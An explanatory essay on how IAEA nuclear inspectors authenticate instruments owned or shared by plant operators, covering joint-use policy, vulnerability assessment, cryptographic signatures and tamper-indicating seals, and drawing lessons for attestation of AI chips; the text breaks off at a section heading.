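# How nuclear inspectors authenticate equipment they do not control, and what it implies for AI chip attestation

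## Safeguards, shared equipment and the problem of trust

Nuclear safeguards are the measures inspectors use to verify that no one has diverted nuclear material from its declared peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, applies them in the great majority of states. Its inspectors use scales, radiation detectors, cameras and seals. The IAEA owns many of these devices, but others belong to the inspected plant, the state or another inspectorate, so it has had to work out when it can use readings from devices it does not control. Governments that want to regulate the chips that run artificial intelligence now face a similar problem.

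At the Georges Besse II plant in Pierrelatte, France, for example, the company Orano uses gas centrifuges to enrich uranium, raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 until the material can fuel a power reactor. The same technology could raise it further, towards weapons material. Uranium enters and leaves the process as uranium hexafluoride in large cylinders. Feed cylinders empty, while product cylinders fill with enriched material and tails cylinders with the depleted remainder. At each station the cylinder rests on load cells, sensors that turn weight into an electrical signal. *Building Confidence in Approaches for Monitoring the Weight of UF6 Cylinders* explains that operators install them for process control. Inspectors want the same readings because a cylinder that loses weight at a station where the operator declared no feed would be a sign of undeclared production.

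*The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021) describes how the readings reach the inspectors. The operator's own controllers collect the signals and release the weights every ten minutes, because a faster feed could reveal how the centrifuges perform. The data then pass through a data diode, which lets information travel in only one direction, to servers controlled by Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community) and also used by the IAEA. In 2008 the project's planners considered splitting the analogue signal at the load cell but judged it unrealistic, so the inspectors see a weight only after the operator's electronics have processed it.

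A program called Inspector Studio then tests whether the uranium that went in matches what came out. If *F*, *P* and *T* stand for the masses of uranium in feed, product and tails, and *x* for the share of uranium-235 in each, two balances must hold:

*F* = *P* + *T*

*x*<sub>F</sub>*F* = *x*<sub>P</sub>*P* + *x*<sub>T</sub>*T*

The program can use these to calculate the product's enrichment, given the enrichment reported for the tails: *x*<sub>P</sub> = (*x*<sub>F</sub>*F* − *x*<sub>T</sub>*T*) / *P*. The quantities in this equation come from the operator's instruments and declarations. An undeclared feed cylinder would make the figures disagree if the load cells under it gave its true weight. But an operator who could falsify the readings at the feed station, and at the stations where the extra product and tails were withdrawn, could make the figures agree again.

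The IAEA therefore kept its unannounced inspections, in which inspectors check which feed stations hold cylinders and take samples from the process. Since adopting the approach in November 2020, it has still cut its inspection effort at the plant by 60 per cent, measured in person-days. It has also suspended the monthly inspections and the requirement that the operator hold cylinders until an inspector has seen them.

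### Who declares and who verifies

Under the division of labour set out in the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), the plant operator measures its nuclear material and keeps the records. A state authority regulates the operator, checks the quality of its figures and sends them to the IAEA as the state's declaration. In some parts of the world, a regional body such as Euratom does this work for several states. Euratom also sends its own inspectors into plants. The IAEA then verifies the declarations.

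Declarations follow an accounting method that the guidance compares to banking. The state divides its nuclear plants into material balance areas and records an opening balance, additions, subtractions and a closing balance for each. All of these figures come from measurements, usually the operator's. If an area began the period with 1,000 kg of uranium, received 400 kg and shipped 350 kg, its recorded balance is 1,050 kg. If the operator then takes a physical inventory and finds 1,047 kg, the remaining 3 kg are "material unaccounted for", and the inspectors have to judge whether measurement error can explain the gap.

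The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes three levels of precision at which inspectors test such figures. They count items to see whether any are missing. They weigh items and measure their radiation, with an accuracy of a few per cent, to see whether part of the contents is missing. They also send samples to a laboratory, where chemical analysis with an error typically below 1 per cent can reveal that small amounts have been diverted over a long time. Since 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors has also held that a declaration must be complete as well as correct, so inspectors look for material the state should have declared but did not.

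Safeguards would be pointless if the IAEA simply adopted the operator's results, because other states rely on its findings to avoid relying on the inspected state's word. A conclusion is independent if the IAEA can defend it without having to trust the party it inspects. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009), a set of slides from the IAEA and Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, reports that partners who share equipment with the IAEA often resent the resulting restrictions and ask why it does not trust them. The slides answer that the trust these partners want would in many cases let them alter the equipment or the data. IAEA staff must treat the partner as a potential adversary unless the Director General orders otherwise. According to the slides, without adequate protection, "I don't know" is the only valid answer to whether anyone has ever tampered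 with the IAEA's equipment.

### Full use, but independent measurement

France is one of the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty does not require it to accept IAEA safeguards. Georges Besse II comes under a separate agreement between France, Euratom and the IAEA. Non-nuclear-weapon states that have joined the treaty must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Their agreements follow a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known to specialists as INFCIRC/153.

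Two of its paragraphs are in tension. Paragraph 7 requires the state to run its own system of accounting for and control of nuclear material, and requires the IAEA to verify that system's findings. The verification must include "independent measurements and observations", though the IAEA must also take due account of how effective the state's system is. Paragraph 31 requires the IAEA to make "full use" of the state's system and avoid "unnecessary duplication" of the state's accounting and control activities. A state with an excellent scale could therefore cite paragraph 31 to question the need for a second, IAEA scale beside it.

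The wording gives the IAEA a reasonable answer. Paragraph 31 opens by referring back to paragraph 7, so the IAEA must make full use of the state's system as part of its duty to verify that system. Paragraph 31 also prohibits only unnecessary duplication, and a second measurement that the IAEA needs to test the first is hardly unnecessary. Neither paragraph contains the words "independent conclusion". That idea comes from the IAEA's 2016 guidance, in which the IAEA interprets paragraph 7 as requiring it to reach its conclusions independently. The guidance states that it has no legal force, and a state might dispute that interpretation. But independent measurements would seem to have little purpose if the IAEA then based its conclusion on someone else's.

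Paragraphs 74 and 75 of the IAEA's model text give inspectors options between duplicating the operator's scale and trusting it blindly. Inspectors may verify that the operator's instruments work and hold their calibration, watch the operator take samples, and obtain duplicates. They may also arrange to use their own equipment, but they need the state's agreement to install it permanently. Paragraph 81 allows lighter inspection where the state has a good accounting system. The criteria include how functionally independent operators are of that system and whether the state's reports agree with what the IAEA has independently verified, so lighter inspection depends on earlier checks.

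There are also practical reasons to share equipment. Tolk and Zendel argue that inspectors in highly automated plants need elaborate and expensive instruments deep inside the process areas, and that sharing them becomes the only viable way to meet the IAEA's goals. Sharing can also save money, spare the operator some disruption and reduce the radiation dose to inspectors and technicians. But they warn that it raises doubts about the independence of the result and helps a would-be cheat, who knows exactly how the instrument performs. They add that protective measures can cost more than sharing saves.

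### Four ownership arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the IAEA owns the instrument, selects its design, seals its housing and controls the keys that protect its data. But the device stays for years in someone else's building, where the operator can reach the cables and change the surroundings. The data may also pass through equipment the IAEA does not own. Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008), in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*, mention an installation whose data cross the host country's network and are stored on its computers. The IAEA can accept this because cryptography already protects the data when they leave the instrument.

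Two inspectorates may also share equipment. The IAEA can trust Euratom more easily than it can trust an operator, because Euratom has its own duty to detect diversion and runs no enrichment plant. But the two are separate bodies, and each must reach its own conclusions. At Georges Besse II, Euratom visits more often than the IAEA. Vial and colleagues report that Euratom's inspectors maintain the server system there and carry out physical verifications that the IAEA later authenticates.

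When the IAEA shares an instrument with the operator, the operator gives up much of its control. The IAEA examines and seals the device. After that, the operator may open it only with an inspector present, must get approval for every software change, and may have to wait until after it has made its declaration to receive some of the data.

In the remaining arrangement, the operator owns and controls the instrument and passes on the data, as with the load cells at Georges Besse II. Tolk and Zendel allow two uses for data from such "non-trusted" equipment. The IAEA may treat the data as additional information and check whether they are consistent with what it knows from other sources. In some cases it may rely on them more heavily, if further measures can establish that they are authentic. The second use demands much more of the data, because the IAEA could discard a consistency check and still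 have a conclusion, but data that the conclusion depends on must withstand an accusation of fraud.

An instrument whose data serve the IAEA and at least one other party is usually called joint-use equipment, whoever owns it. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) uses the term only for equipment that the agency has authorised for such use, under a policy with its own conditions. A joint-use arrangement sets out who may touch, maintain, read and change the equipment. A single reading can pass through more than one arrangement. At Georges Besse II, for example, Orano's load cell measures a weight, and the reading is sent to a server that two inspectorates share. Protecting the server well cannot correct a false reading from the load cell.

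### Two meanings of authentication

Engineers use "authentication" in at least two senses, and Tolk and colleagues warn that this causes confusion. In the narrow sense, it means adding a cryptographic mark to data so that a recipient can tell where the data came from and whether anyone has changed them. In the wide sense, it means the whole process of establishing that a system is secure and that its data accurately reflect conditions in the plant. Tolk and colleagues call the narrow sense "data authentication" and reserve "authentication" for the wide one, a usage worth following.

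The definition in the IAEA's glossary is closer to the narrow sense. It defines authentication measures as those that assure the IAEA that information is genuine and comes from a particular piece of equipment. According to the glossary, certified algorithms contribute significantly to that assurance for digital data. A separate entry covers security critical components, the parts a device's security depends on. If one of them is compromised, the IAEA cannot authenticate the device's output or use it to draw conclusions.

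Damico's 2011 slides on a planned data-sharing system at a US centrifuge plant, *Louisiana Enrichment Services Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant Authentication Issues*, list ways to deceive a weighing scale, such as pressing a thumb on the platform. Someone could also add or remove weights to falsify the tare, the weight of the empty cylinder, which inspectors must subtract to find the weight of the contents. Even perfect cryptography would detect neither trick, because the device would sign the wrong weight and the signature would still be valid.

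Authentication in the wide sense also helps an honest operator. If the data are unprotected, an error or a third party's interference can look like diversion, and the operator has no good way to prove its innocence.

### Codes, signatures and keys

Data authentication depends on keys, which are long numbers that an outsider cannot guess. Suppose a scale records 9,120 kg at 14:10 and sends the record across a plant network. One way to protect the record is a message authentication code. The scale and the IAEA hold the same secret key. The scale applies a mathematical function to the record and the key to produce a short string, the code, and sends it with the record. The IAEA repeats the calculation when it receives the record. If someone has changed 9,120 to 9,020, the two codes will differ, and without the key that person cannot compute a matching one. But anyone who can check a code can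 also produce one, so an operator given the key to verify the scale's readings could also forge them.

A digital signature removes this weakness with two linked keys. The private key stays inside the scale, which uses it to compute a signature from the record. Anyone can use the public key to check whether a signature matches a record, but nobody can use it to make a signature, because deriving the private key from it would take an impractical amount of computing. The IAEA, Euratom and the operator can therefore all check the same reading without being able to forge it. A signer also cannot easily deny having signed a record, a property called "non-repudiation" that the IAEA's equipment handbook requires for operators' declarations.

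A signature alone does not stop an adversary from storing a properly signed record from a quiet day and sending it again later, so instruments include a time or a running count in what they sign. A signature also leaves the record readable. Hiding the contents requires separate encryption, which scrambles data so that only the holder of the right key can restore them. According to Tolk and Zendel, the device must sign the data before an adversary has any chance to modify them.

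A public key is only a number, so someone also has to vouch that it belongs to this scale and not to another device. Usually a certificate authority does this by issuing a certificate, a signed statement that ties the key to its owner. For the electronic mailbox through which states can send declarations, the state authority and the IAEA choose a certificate authority that they trust, because a dishonest certificate authority could pass off an impostor's key as genuine.

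AI chips raise the same question. A regulator may want to know which chips a data centre holds and what firmware they run, and a chip can supply an attestation, a signed report on its own identity, firmware and settings. But the chipmaker designed the circuits that measure those settings and sign the report. It also vouches for the keys and may run the service that checks the result. A valid signature shows the regulator that the report was signed with a key the chipmaker vouches for. Whether the report is true depends on the chipmaker's design and conduct, much as the accuracy of a weight recorded at Georges Besse II depends on Orano's load cells until an inspector checks in person.

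## How the IAEA decides whether to accept shared equipment

IAEA inspectors relied on operators' instruments long before the agency had rules for doing so. They first inspected a reprocessing plant in 1969, at West Valley, New York. Such plants dissolve used reactor fuel to separate the plutonium and uranium from the waste. The inspectors mostly watched the operator take measurements and copied down the readings. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) puts "independent" in quotation marks when describing those readings and concludes that inspectors needed more measurements of their own.

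In the 1980s the design of new plants made such measurements harder to get. Gaertner, Yellin and Shea (1987), in *Use of Operator-provided, Installed C/S Equipment in IAEA Safeguards*, reported that the IAEA increasingly had to safeguard plants that handled far more weapons-usable material and ran under remote and automated control. States also wanted lower radiation doses for plant staff and inspectors. Inspectors therefore had less access to the material, and the IAEA's standard surveillance equipment could not do everything these plants required. An operator could supply a system built for its own plant, but the IAEA would then need a way to check whether the system's records were true.

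### The monitor at the Fast Critical Assembly

The Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute supplied such a system at its Fast Critical Assembly in Tokai-mura, a low-power research reactor where researchers could take out and rearrange the plutonium and highly enriched uranium. A computer-controlled portal monitor checked for anyone carrying material out through the doorway, and a penetration monitor covered other openings in the surrounding structure.

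Rundquist and Watkins (1987), in *Authentication of an Operator-provided Containment and Surveillance (C&S) System*, explained why the IAEA's usual methods would not work for that system. Staff would have had to make sure that tampering with any component left a trace, and that the computer controlled the equipment and interpreted its data properly. With so many components, this would have cost far too much. The IAEA considered five cheaper methods. Staff could examine the installation, check the software, authenticate the video record, use IAEA equipment to record each time a sensor's contacts switched, or set off the operator's sensors at random times. Rundquist and Watkins favoured the last method, which they called active authentication, because it can check the entire system by itself.

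When a sensor in the doorway goes off, it sends a signal by cable to the operator's computer, which records an event. If the IAEA sets off the sensor at a moment the operator cannot predict, an event should appear in the record for that time. If it does not, something between the sensor and the record has failed, or someone has interfered with it. Inspectors can check this without opening any cabinets. An operator who wanted to hide a real event would need software that could distinguish it from a test.

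In 1988 Watkins reported in *The Authentication Approach for the Fast Critical Assembly (FCA) Containment and Surveillance* that the IAEA had selected an approach, and stressed how difficult it was to authenticate such a system without intruding on normal operation. *Authentication System for use at the Fast Critical Assembly (FCA)* (1990) describes the design that followed, in which controllers at both monitors independently logged sensor activity with the date and time and simulated the activation of critical sensors at random. Their clocks were synchronized with the operator's, so an inspector could download the log and compare it with the operator's record event by event. According to *Authentication system for the JAERI Fast Critical Facility Advanced Containment and Surveillance* (1992), Sandia, the IAEA and the Japanese institute installed the controllers in November 1991 and began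 a three-month field test that December.

The log was worth having as well as the random tests because the tests could miss brief tampering. Suppose someone had altered the operator's software so that it dropped one event in ten. The chance that it would still record all of 30 random tests is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4 per cent, so the tests would very probably expose the change. But suppose the software dropped events only during the one hour in which someone carried plutonium out. With one test a day at a random time, the chance that a test would fall within that hour is 1 in 24. The log covers this case because the controller would have recorded the real activation that the operator's computer left out.

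Neither method would help if the plutonium never set off the sensor, for example because someone had wrapped it in shielding. A controller that simulates a sensor's activation tests only the steps that follow it, and the log records only activations.

### Four concerns about an operator's design

*Authentication of Operator-Designed Monitoring Systems* (Sonnier, Mangan and colleagues, 1989) divides the general problem into four concerns. Inspectors need protection against tampering with the system's components and with the information passing between them. They also need to confirm that the system processes the information correctly and that its sensors detect the source they are meant to detect.

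An adversary could defeat a doorway monitor by replacing the detector or feeding a false signal into its cable. The software could set the alarm threshold so high that a real removal would count as background radiation. Someone could also carry the material out behind shielding or by a route the sensor does not cover. Seals and cryptography can do much to protect the detector and the cable, but they cannot correct software that was wrong when the operator installed it or detect material that never enters the sensor's field of view. The random tests at the Fast Critical Assembly suited operator-designed equipment because they could reveal some software faults without requiring the IAEA to understand every line of the program.

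Sonnier and colleagues also suggested features that operators could include in their designs to make authentication easier. Between 1988 and 1992, more than 50 specialists from five countries, the European Commission and the IAEA met in the LASCAR forum to discuss how to safeguard large reprocessing plants. Ehinger and Johnson report that the forum preferred independent equipment but accepted that inspectors would sometimes have to use the operator's instruments because money and space were limited. In those cases, it wanted the instruments to be properly authenticated.

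### The steps to approval

The IAEA set out its requirements in Policy Paper 20, *Joint Use of Safeguards Equipment between the IAEA and an External Party*, which took effect on 26 April 2006. The external party may be an operator, a state authority or a regional inspectorate. The main requirements, which Tolk and Zendel described in 2009, appear to have lasted. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel et al., 2019) still lists a joint use arrangement, an independent vulnerability assessment and high-level approval as conditions.

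The process should begin while the plant and the instrument are still being designed. Tolk and Zendel warn that adding authentication to a finished design has proved expensive and may be impossible. Tolk and colleagues describe a plant whose builders had left long sensor cables unprotected, so workers later had to fit several hundred metres of tamper-indicating conduit. In *J-MOX Project*, from about 2024, Chew, Emmer and colleagues describe a plutonium fuel plant under construction in Japan. They state that the IAEA must take part in every step for shared equipment, from requirements and design through procurement and testing to use and maintenance. An operator who buys an instrument before offering it to the IAEA therefore misses the stages when changes would have been cheapest.

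The instrument must then pass the authorization procedure that the IAEA applies to all its inspection equipment. Tolk and colleagues explain that this requires a study of how someone could defeat the device. The study is called a vulnerability review if IAEA experts carry it out and a vulnerability assessment if an outside party does. It can cover a design or a working system, and it should take place before installation so that the IAEA finds flaws before they become expensive to correct.

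Tolk and Zendel require a further vulnerability analysis of shared equipment as the partners will use it, because sharing can create weaknesses even in an approved device. Suppose a motion sensor triggers an IAEA camera. If only the IAEA receives the signals, an intruder has to guess how much movement will start the camera. If the operator also receives the trigger signal, its staff can walk past at different speeds and distances until they know what the sensor misses. Tolk and Zendel therefore require the IAEA to obscure such signals. They also point out that a partner who receives the data will know when the equipment has failed and could take advantage of the failure.

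An IAEA working draft of May 2001 proposed three levels of vulnerability assessment. DeVaney, Hansen and colleagues (2001), in *A Review of the IAEA Vulnerability Assessment Level Scheme*, describe how the draft adapted the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of information technology. The standard defines seven levels of scrutiny, from basic functional testing up to formal verification of the design. The IAEA's levels corresponded roughly to the middle three:

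| Draft level | Equipment it was meant for |
|---|---|
| Minimally acceptable | Equipment that supports safeguards but holds no critical safeguards information |
| State of the art | The preferred level for any safeguards equipment |
| Critical equipment | Small, specialised devices that justify a large extra development cost |

DeVaney and colleagues counted 243 criteria in the draft's part on developers, 77 of which covered how the developer had designed and built the product. An assessor therefore needed the developer's documents as well as a sample of the device. If the developer worked for the inspected operator, the operator would have to arrange for outsiders to see those documents. DeVaney and colleagues doubted that developers in some less developed countries could meet even the lowest level.

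Under the draft, the assessor would report how well the equipment had withstood particular attacks and whether its protective features dealt with the threats the IAEA had named, but would not give a pass or fail. Someone at the IAEA would then have to decide whether the remaining weaknesses were tolerable. The assessors were generally experts supplied by member states, and DeVaney and colleagues noted that the IAEA had no programme for certifying them or their laboratories.

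Once the partners know what the system needs, they negotiate the joint use arrangement. According to Finch and colleagues, it has to include every party that shares the equipment, which can mean the IAEA, a regional inspectorate, the state's regulator and the operator. It should restrict access and data, and settle who calibrates the instrument and who does routine maintenance. These details can determine whether an operator wants to share. An operator whose process depends on the instrument may prefer to buy a second one if a failure at night would have to wait for an IAEA technician. Tolk and colleagues advise against joint use where the operator cannot tolerate a delay in receiving the data.

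The Deputy Director General who heads the IAEA's Department of Safeguards must approve each arrangement, so an approval covers only a particular use by particular partners. A device that the IAEA shares in one plant does not automatically qualify in another. Tolk and colleagues note that even after approval, a large enough software change could require a new vulnerability study.

### The assumed adversary

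A vulnerability study has to specify who might attack the equipment. Tolk and colleagues name the facility operator, supported by its state. The operator knows the building and can get near the equipment every day, while the state can contribute cryptographers, computers and factories. Tolk and Zendel call this adversary the "National Level Threat" and assume it knows everything about the system except the passwords and the secret or private keys.

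Cryptographers have long made the same assumption. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system must remain secure even if an enemy knows its design. This assumption is realistic for shared equipment, since the partner may have designed it.

Tolk and Zendel assume the adversary has several other advantages. It can probably obtain a copy of the equipment to practise on, and it may know of unpublished software flaws. It can make an exact replacement for any housing it damages while breaking in, so an undamaged housing is weak evidence against tampering unless inspectors can tell that it is the original. It also has full access to everything outside the tamper-indicating enclosures, including the cables.

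Some attacks leave the instrument untouched. The adversary may measure the equipment's electromagnetic emissions to learn when it is taking a reading. The adversary can also change what the instrument measures. For example, an operator who had removed some plutonium from a container could place another radiation source nearby so that a detector recorded the expected count. Tolk and Zendel assume that the adversary can build complex sources and has plenty of time to study how the equipment responds to them.

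The IAEA has practical reasons to treat all partners alike, though an operator with a clean record may find the protections insulting. A trusted partner could use its access to alter the equipment, and an instrument may stay in a plant for decades, during which the government and the plant's management can change. If IAEA technicians could relax the protections for partners they trusted, they would in effect be ranking states by honesty, a political judgement for which a vulnerability assessment gives them no basis. Only the Director General can make that judgement, which puts it beyond the authority of even the official who approves joint use arrangements.

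The policy requires the IAEA to pay for a defence against a national laboratory even where the partner is honest, and that costs much more than a defence against a careless technician.

### When sharing is worth the trouble

Tolk and Zendel argue for joint use mainly because it saves money and reduces disruption and radiation dose. They also give a reason that would apply even if the IAEA had an unlimited budget: equipment supplied by the operator or the state may provide data that the IAEA could not get with strictly independent equipment. For example, a heavily shielded cell that the builders have already closed may have no room for a second sensor and no safe way to install one.

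Besides doubting independence, they warn that a partner who sees an instrument's data directly has a better chance of defeating the instrument. If a detector does not register anything below a certain count, an operator who watches its readings can learn that threshold and keep each removal of material below it.

Savings on the purchase price are a poor guide to whether joint use makes sense, because the equipment also has to be protected. The IAEA must account for enclosures, vulnerability studies and seal inspections, and the operator must account for the hours when it cannot repair its own equipment. Sharing seems most worthwhile where a separate IAEA instrument would be physically difficult to install and the partners have planned for authentication from the start. There seems to be least reason to share a cheap sensor in an accessible place, because the IAEA could simply install its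 own.

Finch and colleagues add that some operators' data may be commercially secret or otherwise sensitive. They recommend looking for uses where this matters less, and propose the plants that will seal spent fuel into canisters for permanent burial. Inspectors cannot verify a canister's contents again once it is underground, so they need a reliable record of every fuel assembly up to that point. The operator's cranes, hoists and transporters already carry the assemblies and canisters, and could supply data on their weights and movements. Finch and colleagues think the operator is unlikely to regard these data as sensitive. The IAEA would still have to establish that the weights supplied were correct.

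### Three grades of evidence

Some shared equipment meets every requirement in the policy, and the IAEA can draw safeguards conclusions from its readings as it would from those of its own instruments.

The IAEA may still admit equipment that falls short in some respect if compensating measures address the particular weakness. Tolk and Zendel require the partners to agree on these measures case by case. If an operator must be able to open an instrument for urgent repairs, inspectors cannot rely on a seal to show that nobody has altered the instrument, but they could test it against a known standard after each repair. An early model was the Fast Critical Assembly, where the IAEA left the operator's system in place and added controllers to test it. Chew and colleagues describe a current case at the J-MOX plant, where an operator's system will measure material left in glove boxes, the sealed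 cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. The IAEA has to work out how to split the system's signals securely and authenticate the data.

Without such measures, the IAEA may use the operator's data only to check whether they are consistent with other information. Such a check is more useful when it finds a disagreement than when it finds agreement. Suppose an honest operator's records agree with its declaration 95 times in 100, with innocent errors accounting for the other five. If a cheat can falsify every record perfectly, its records will agree just as often, and the inspectors will learn nothing from the comparison. If a cheat's records agree only 50 times in 100, they are ten times as likely to disagree as an honest operator's. They are still about half as likely to agree, so agreement offers only modest reassurance.

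The harder records are to falsify, the more their agreement can reassure inspectors. At a small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, which ran from 1971 to 1990, inspectors followed the contents of 25 tanks using the operator's strip-chart recorders, which drew each reading as a line on moving paper. The IAEA had not authenticated the recorders, but Ehinger and Johnson report that inspectors used the charts several times to resolve discrepancies or confirm the operator's declarations. When liquid moves from one tank to another, one line should fall as another rises, so a false account would have required someone to coordinate several charts by hand. Ehinger and Johnson judge that this would have taken great effort.

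The inspectors at Karlsruhe took some reassurance from data they had no formal reason to trust. This seems reasonable, because the data were on paper and altering many records consistently would have been slow. A modern plant keeps such readings in a database, where a program could alter 25 records consistently in less time than it once took to redraw one line. Agreement among the records would then be much weaker evidence, even if there were as many of them or more.

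### Whether the IAEA applies the rules too strictly

The year after Policy Paper 20 took effect, a group from seven US national laboratories criticised how the IAEA was applying it. In *Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New Reprocessing Facilities*, Durst, Therios and colleagues (2007) called the prevailing interpretation "very restrictive" and wrote of the "supposed need" to derive independent conclusions from plant instruments. They wanted the United States to negotiate a more flexible interpretation, under which the IAEA would apply the full requirements to instruments of primary importance for safeguards and accept complementary data from the plant's many other instruments under less strict requirements.

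US planners were considering a reprocessing plant with a capacity of 3,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Spent fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium, so the plant would process around 2.5 tonnes of plutonium a month. A measurement error of 1 per cent would amount to 25 kg, while the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of 8 kg within a month. Better accounting alone could not solve this problem, and Durst and colleagues hoped that data from ordinary instruments across the plant would help. These instruments could show whether pumps, tanks and chemical supplies were operating as the operator's declaration implied.

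Durst and colleagues give the example of a process that uses an electric current to separate metals in molten salt. The operator monitors the voltage to control product quality. A voltage above the normal range can also indicate that the product contains more plutonium and similar elements than the design allows, which would interest an inspector. They observe that if the IAEA cannot accept a shared voltage sensor, someone will have to install a separate one. Having to duplicate sensors across a plant could lead the IAEA to do without much useful information.

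Keith Tolk of Sandia co-wrote the report, so he knew about the complaint when he and Zendel presented their slides two years later. The slides contain much of the answer, which is that an instrument the IAEA uses only for consistency checks does not have to meet the full joint-use requirements. An inspector could therefore look at the operator's voltage readings and ask about an odd one, but could not treat a normal reading as proof that the operator had made only what it declared unless additional measures established that the reading was authentic.

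That partly matches the division between primary and complementary instruments that Durst and colleagues proposed. The remaining disagreement is over what inspectors should do when complementary data look reassuring. If they then visit less often or take fewer samples, the data have begun to replace evidence that the IAEA collected for itself, even if the instrument is labelled complementary. Durst and colleagues were willing to take a state's record into account here. In a separate proposal for random rather than complete verification, they made the lighter approach conditional on acceptable non-proliferation credentials and a history of cooperation.

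There is some case for fewer checks after a good record, since the IAEA's model agreement also allows lighter inspection where a state has a good accounting system. But the remaining checks must still be able to reveal a change in behaviour. The unannounced inspections at Georges Besse II serve that purpose. Without them, the IAEA would be relying on the operator's load cells for a conclusion its staff could not independently test.

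## Keeping the instrument itself from being altered

The IAEA approves a design for a particular use, but its inspectors have to rely on an individual unit, which someone may have altered or swapped for a copy since the vulnerability assessment. For example, if the IAEA and an operator plan to share a radiation detector in a plutonium store, the manufacturer, a shipping company, the IAEA and the operator will all have access to it at some point. The IAEA needs some assurance about what happened to the detector while each of them had access.

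Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, follow equipment from its first requirements to its disposal and list who could interfere with it along the way. They note that most electronic systems face relatively little risk once they are in use, because the owner controls access to them. But a safeguards instrument is used in the operator's building, so installation and use are potentially high-risk stages for the IAEA.

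### Before the instrument reaches the plant

At first the detector exists only as documents on the networks of the IAEA and the developer. An insider could, perhaps unknowingly, ask for a feature that would make later interference easier. Haddal and colleagues therefore want every feature tied to a current need. If the detector does not need a wireless link, the designer should preferably leave out the hardware rather than switch it off in software, because software can also switch it back on.

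The manufacturer has custody of the detector while building it but may know little about where the parts have been. The processor and the firmware (the software built into a component) can come from suppliers the IAEA has never dealt with. The IAEA prefers commercial products because they cost less, and Haddal and colleagues report that makers of safeguards equipment outsource some components. They add that the safeguards market is small enough that people can tell from an order who the customer is. Someone tampering with a circuit board made for an IAEA seal would know its likely destination, which is hard to know for an ordinary commercial processor.

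Most protections at this stage are contractual. The IAEA can require the manufacturer to vet its subcontractors, admit auditors and keep design files on a network with no internet connection. An audit can establish that the company followed these rules, but not that every processor in a shipment matches its published design.

Vulnerability reviewers come from a different member state's support programme than the equipment's developers, so the developers do not assess their own work. The IAEA also tests the detector at headquarters. For unattended systems the test typically lasts 90 days, the usual time between inspectors' visits. It exposes early failures and wrong settings but would miss a hidden function that stayed dormant, and the good result could then give the IAEA unwarranted confidence. Authorisation can take several years, by which time the design's protections may be out of date.

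Carriers and customs officers have custody of the equipment on its way to the plant. Tolk and colleagues require a tamper-indicating enclosure whenever an unauthorised person might reach the equipment, including during shipment and in storage. A locked cabinet is enough only if the IAEA has certified the cabinet and its lock for this purpose or has equivalent security in place. Someone who gets past a lock may leave no sign of it.

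Software needs a separate check. The vendor calculates the file's hash, a short string that acts as a fingerprint, and sends it to the IAEA by a different route from the software, such as telephone. The IAEA then calculates the hash of the file it received. If the two match, nobody changed the file on the way, though the vendor's original may already have contained malicious code.

The IAEA has to track custody of a large amount of equipment. At the end of June 2025, it had about 55,600 active items in its safeguards asset registry, deployed at headquarters and in 59 states. It can now inventory some systems remotely over their data links, so inspectors do not have to find and list them in the plant.

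### Enclosures and seals

Once technicians have installed the detector, the operator has physical custody of it. The operator's staff may walk past it every day, while inspectors may not return for three months. The IAEA's seals are meant to ensure that anyone who opens the equipment leaves evidence of it. The agency's equipment handbook stresses that seals provide no physical protection.

A seal typically closes a loop of wire or optical fibre that runs through the fastening of a door or lid. If someone opens the door, the loop or the seal should show it. But *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) explains that a seal on the door does not reveal a hole in the back of the cabinet. The walls must therefore show damage too. Some IAEA equipment has a housing of anodised aluminium, whose oxidised surface looks different from the metal beneath, so a cut is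 hard to disguise. Other housings use glass or ceramic, which shatter. The IAEA's handbook treats the container, the wire and the seal as one system and requires inspectors to examine all of them.

These passive protections need no power and are usually cheap, but an inspector can detect tampering only by examining them. The inspector has to see every side, which can be impossible if the cabinet stands against a wall. Equipment is also easily damaged in a working plant, where a trolley can leave a scratch that an inspector cannot confidently distinguish from an attempt to get in.

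Active sensors monitor the enclosure continuously. In EOSS, an electronic seal described in the IAEA's handbook, light pulses pass through a fibre loop about eight times a second, and the seal records when the loop opened and for how long. A foil of fine wires lines the housing to detect drilling. If the seal detects an attempt to open its electronics, it erases the keys it uses to authenticate and encrypt data. An emergency battery that lasts about ten years reserves enough power for the erasure. The seal is then unusable, so the person who opened it cannot produce convincing records with it.

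Active sensors need power, cost more and can fail. Some also detect a change that an intruder could reverse. A light sensor in a dark cabinet registers an open door, but the cabinet is dark again once the door closes. Smartt and Gastelum therefore require such sensors to record the event in an authenticated log that nobody can erase. Tolk and colleagues would combine several layers of active detection, and think inspectors might then need to examine the passive features only when something looked wrong.

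No enclosure can show that the detector was trustworthy when the IAEA sealed it. If a supplier had put a hidden function into the processor, an intact seal would only confirm that the function was still there.

Inspectors also need to know that they are looking at the original seal. Since the 1960s the IAEA has used a metal cap seal with unique markings on the inside. Inspectors cut it off and sent it to headquarters, where staff compared the scratches and solder smears with a picture taken before installation. Staff were checking about 20,000 seals a year this way when the IAEA published its handbook in 2011. The results came too late for inspectors to follow up a problem while they were still at the plant. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) lists more timely inspection as a benefit of checking seals in the field.

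The replacement is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, and each seal has a unique pattern etched on it, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. An inspector can check the seal on the spot with a handheld reader. The IAEA reported in 2025 that it was gradually replacing the metal seals with this type. It had also begun to replace EOSS with a newer electronic seal, which it had installed in eight facilities in four states.

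### The missing conduit

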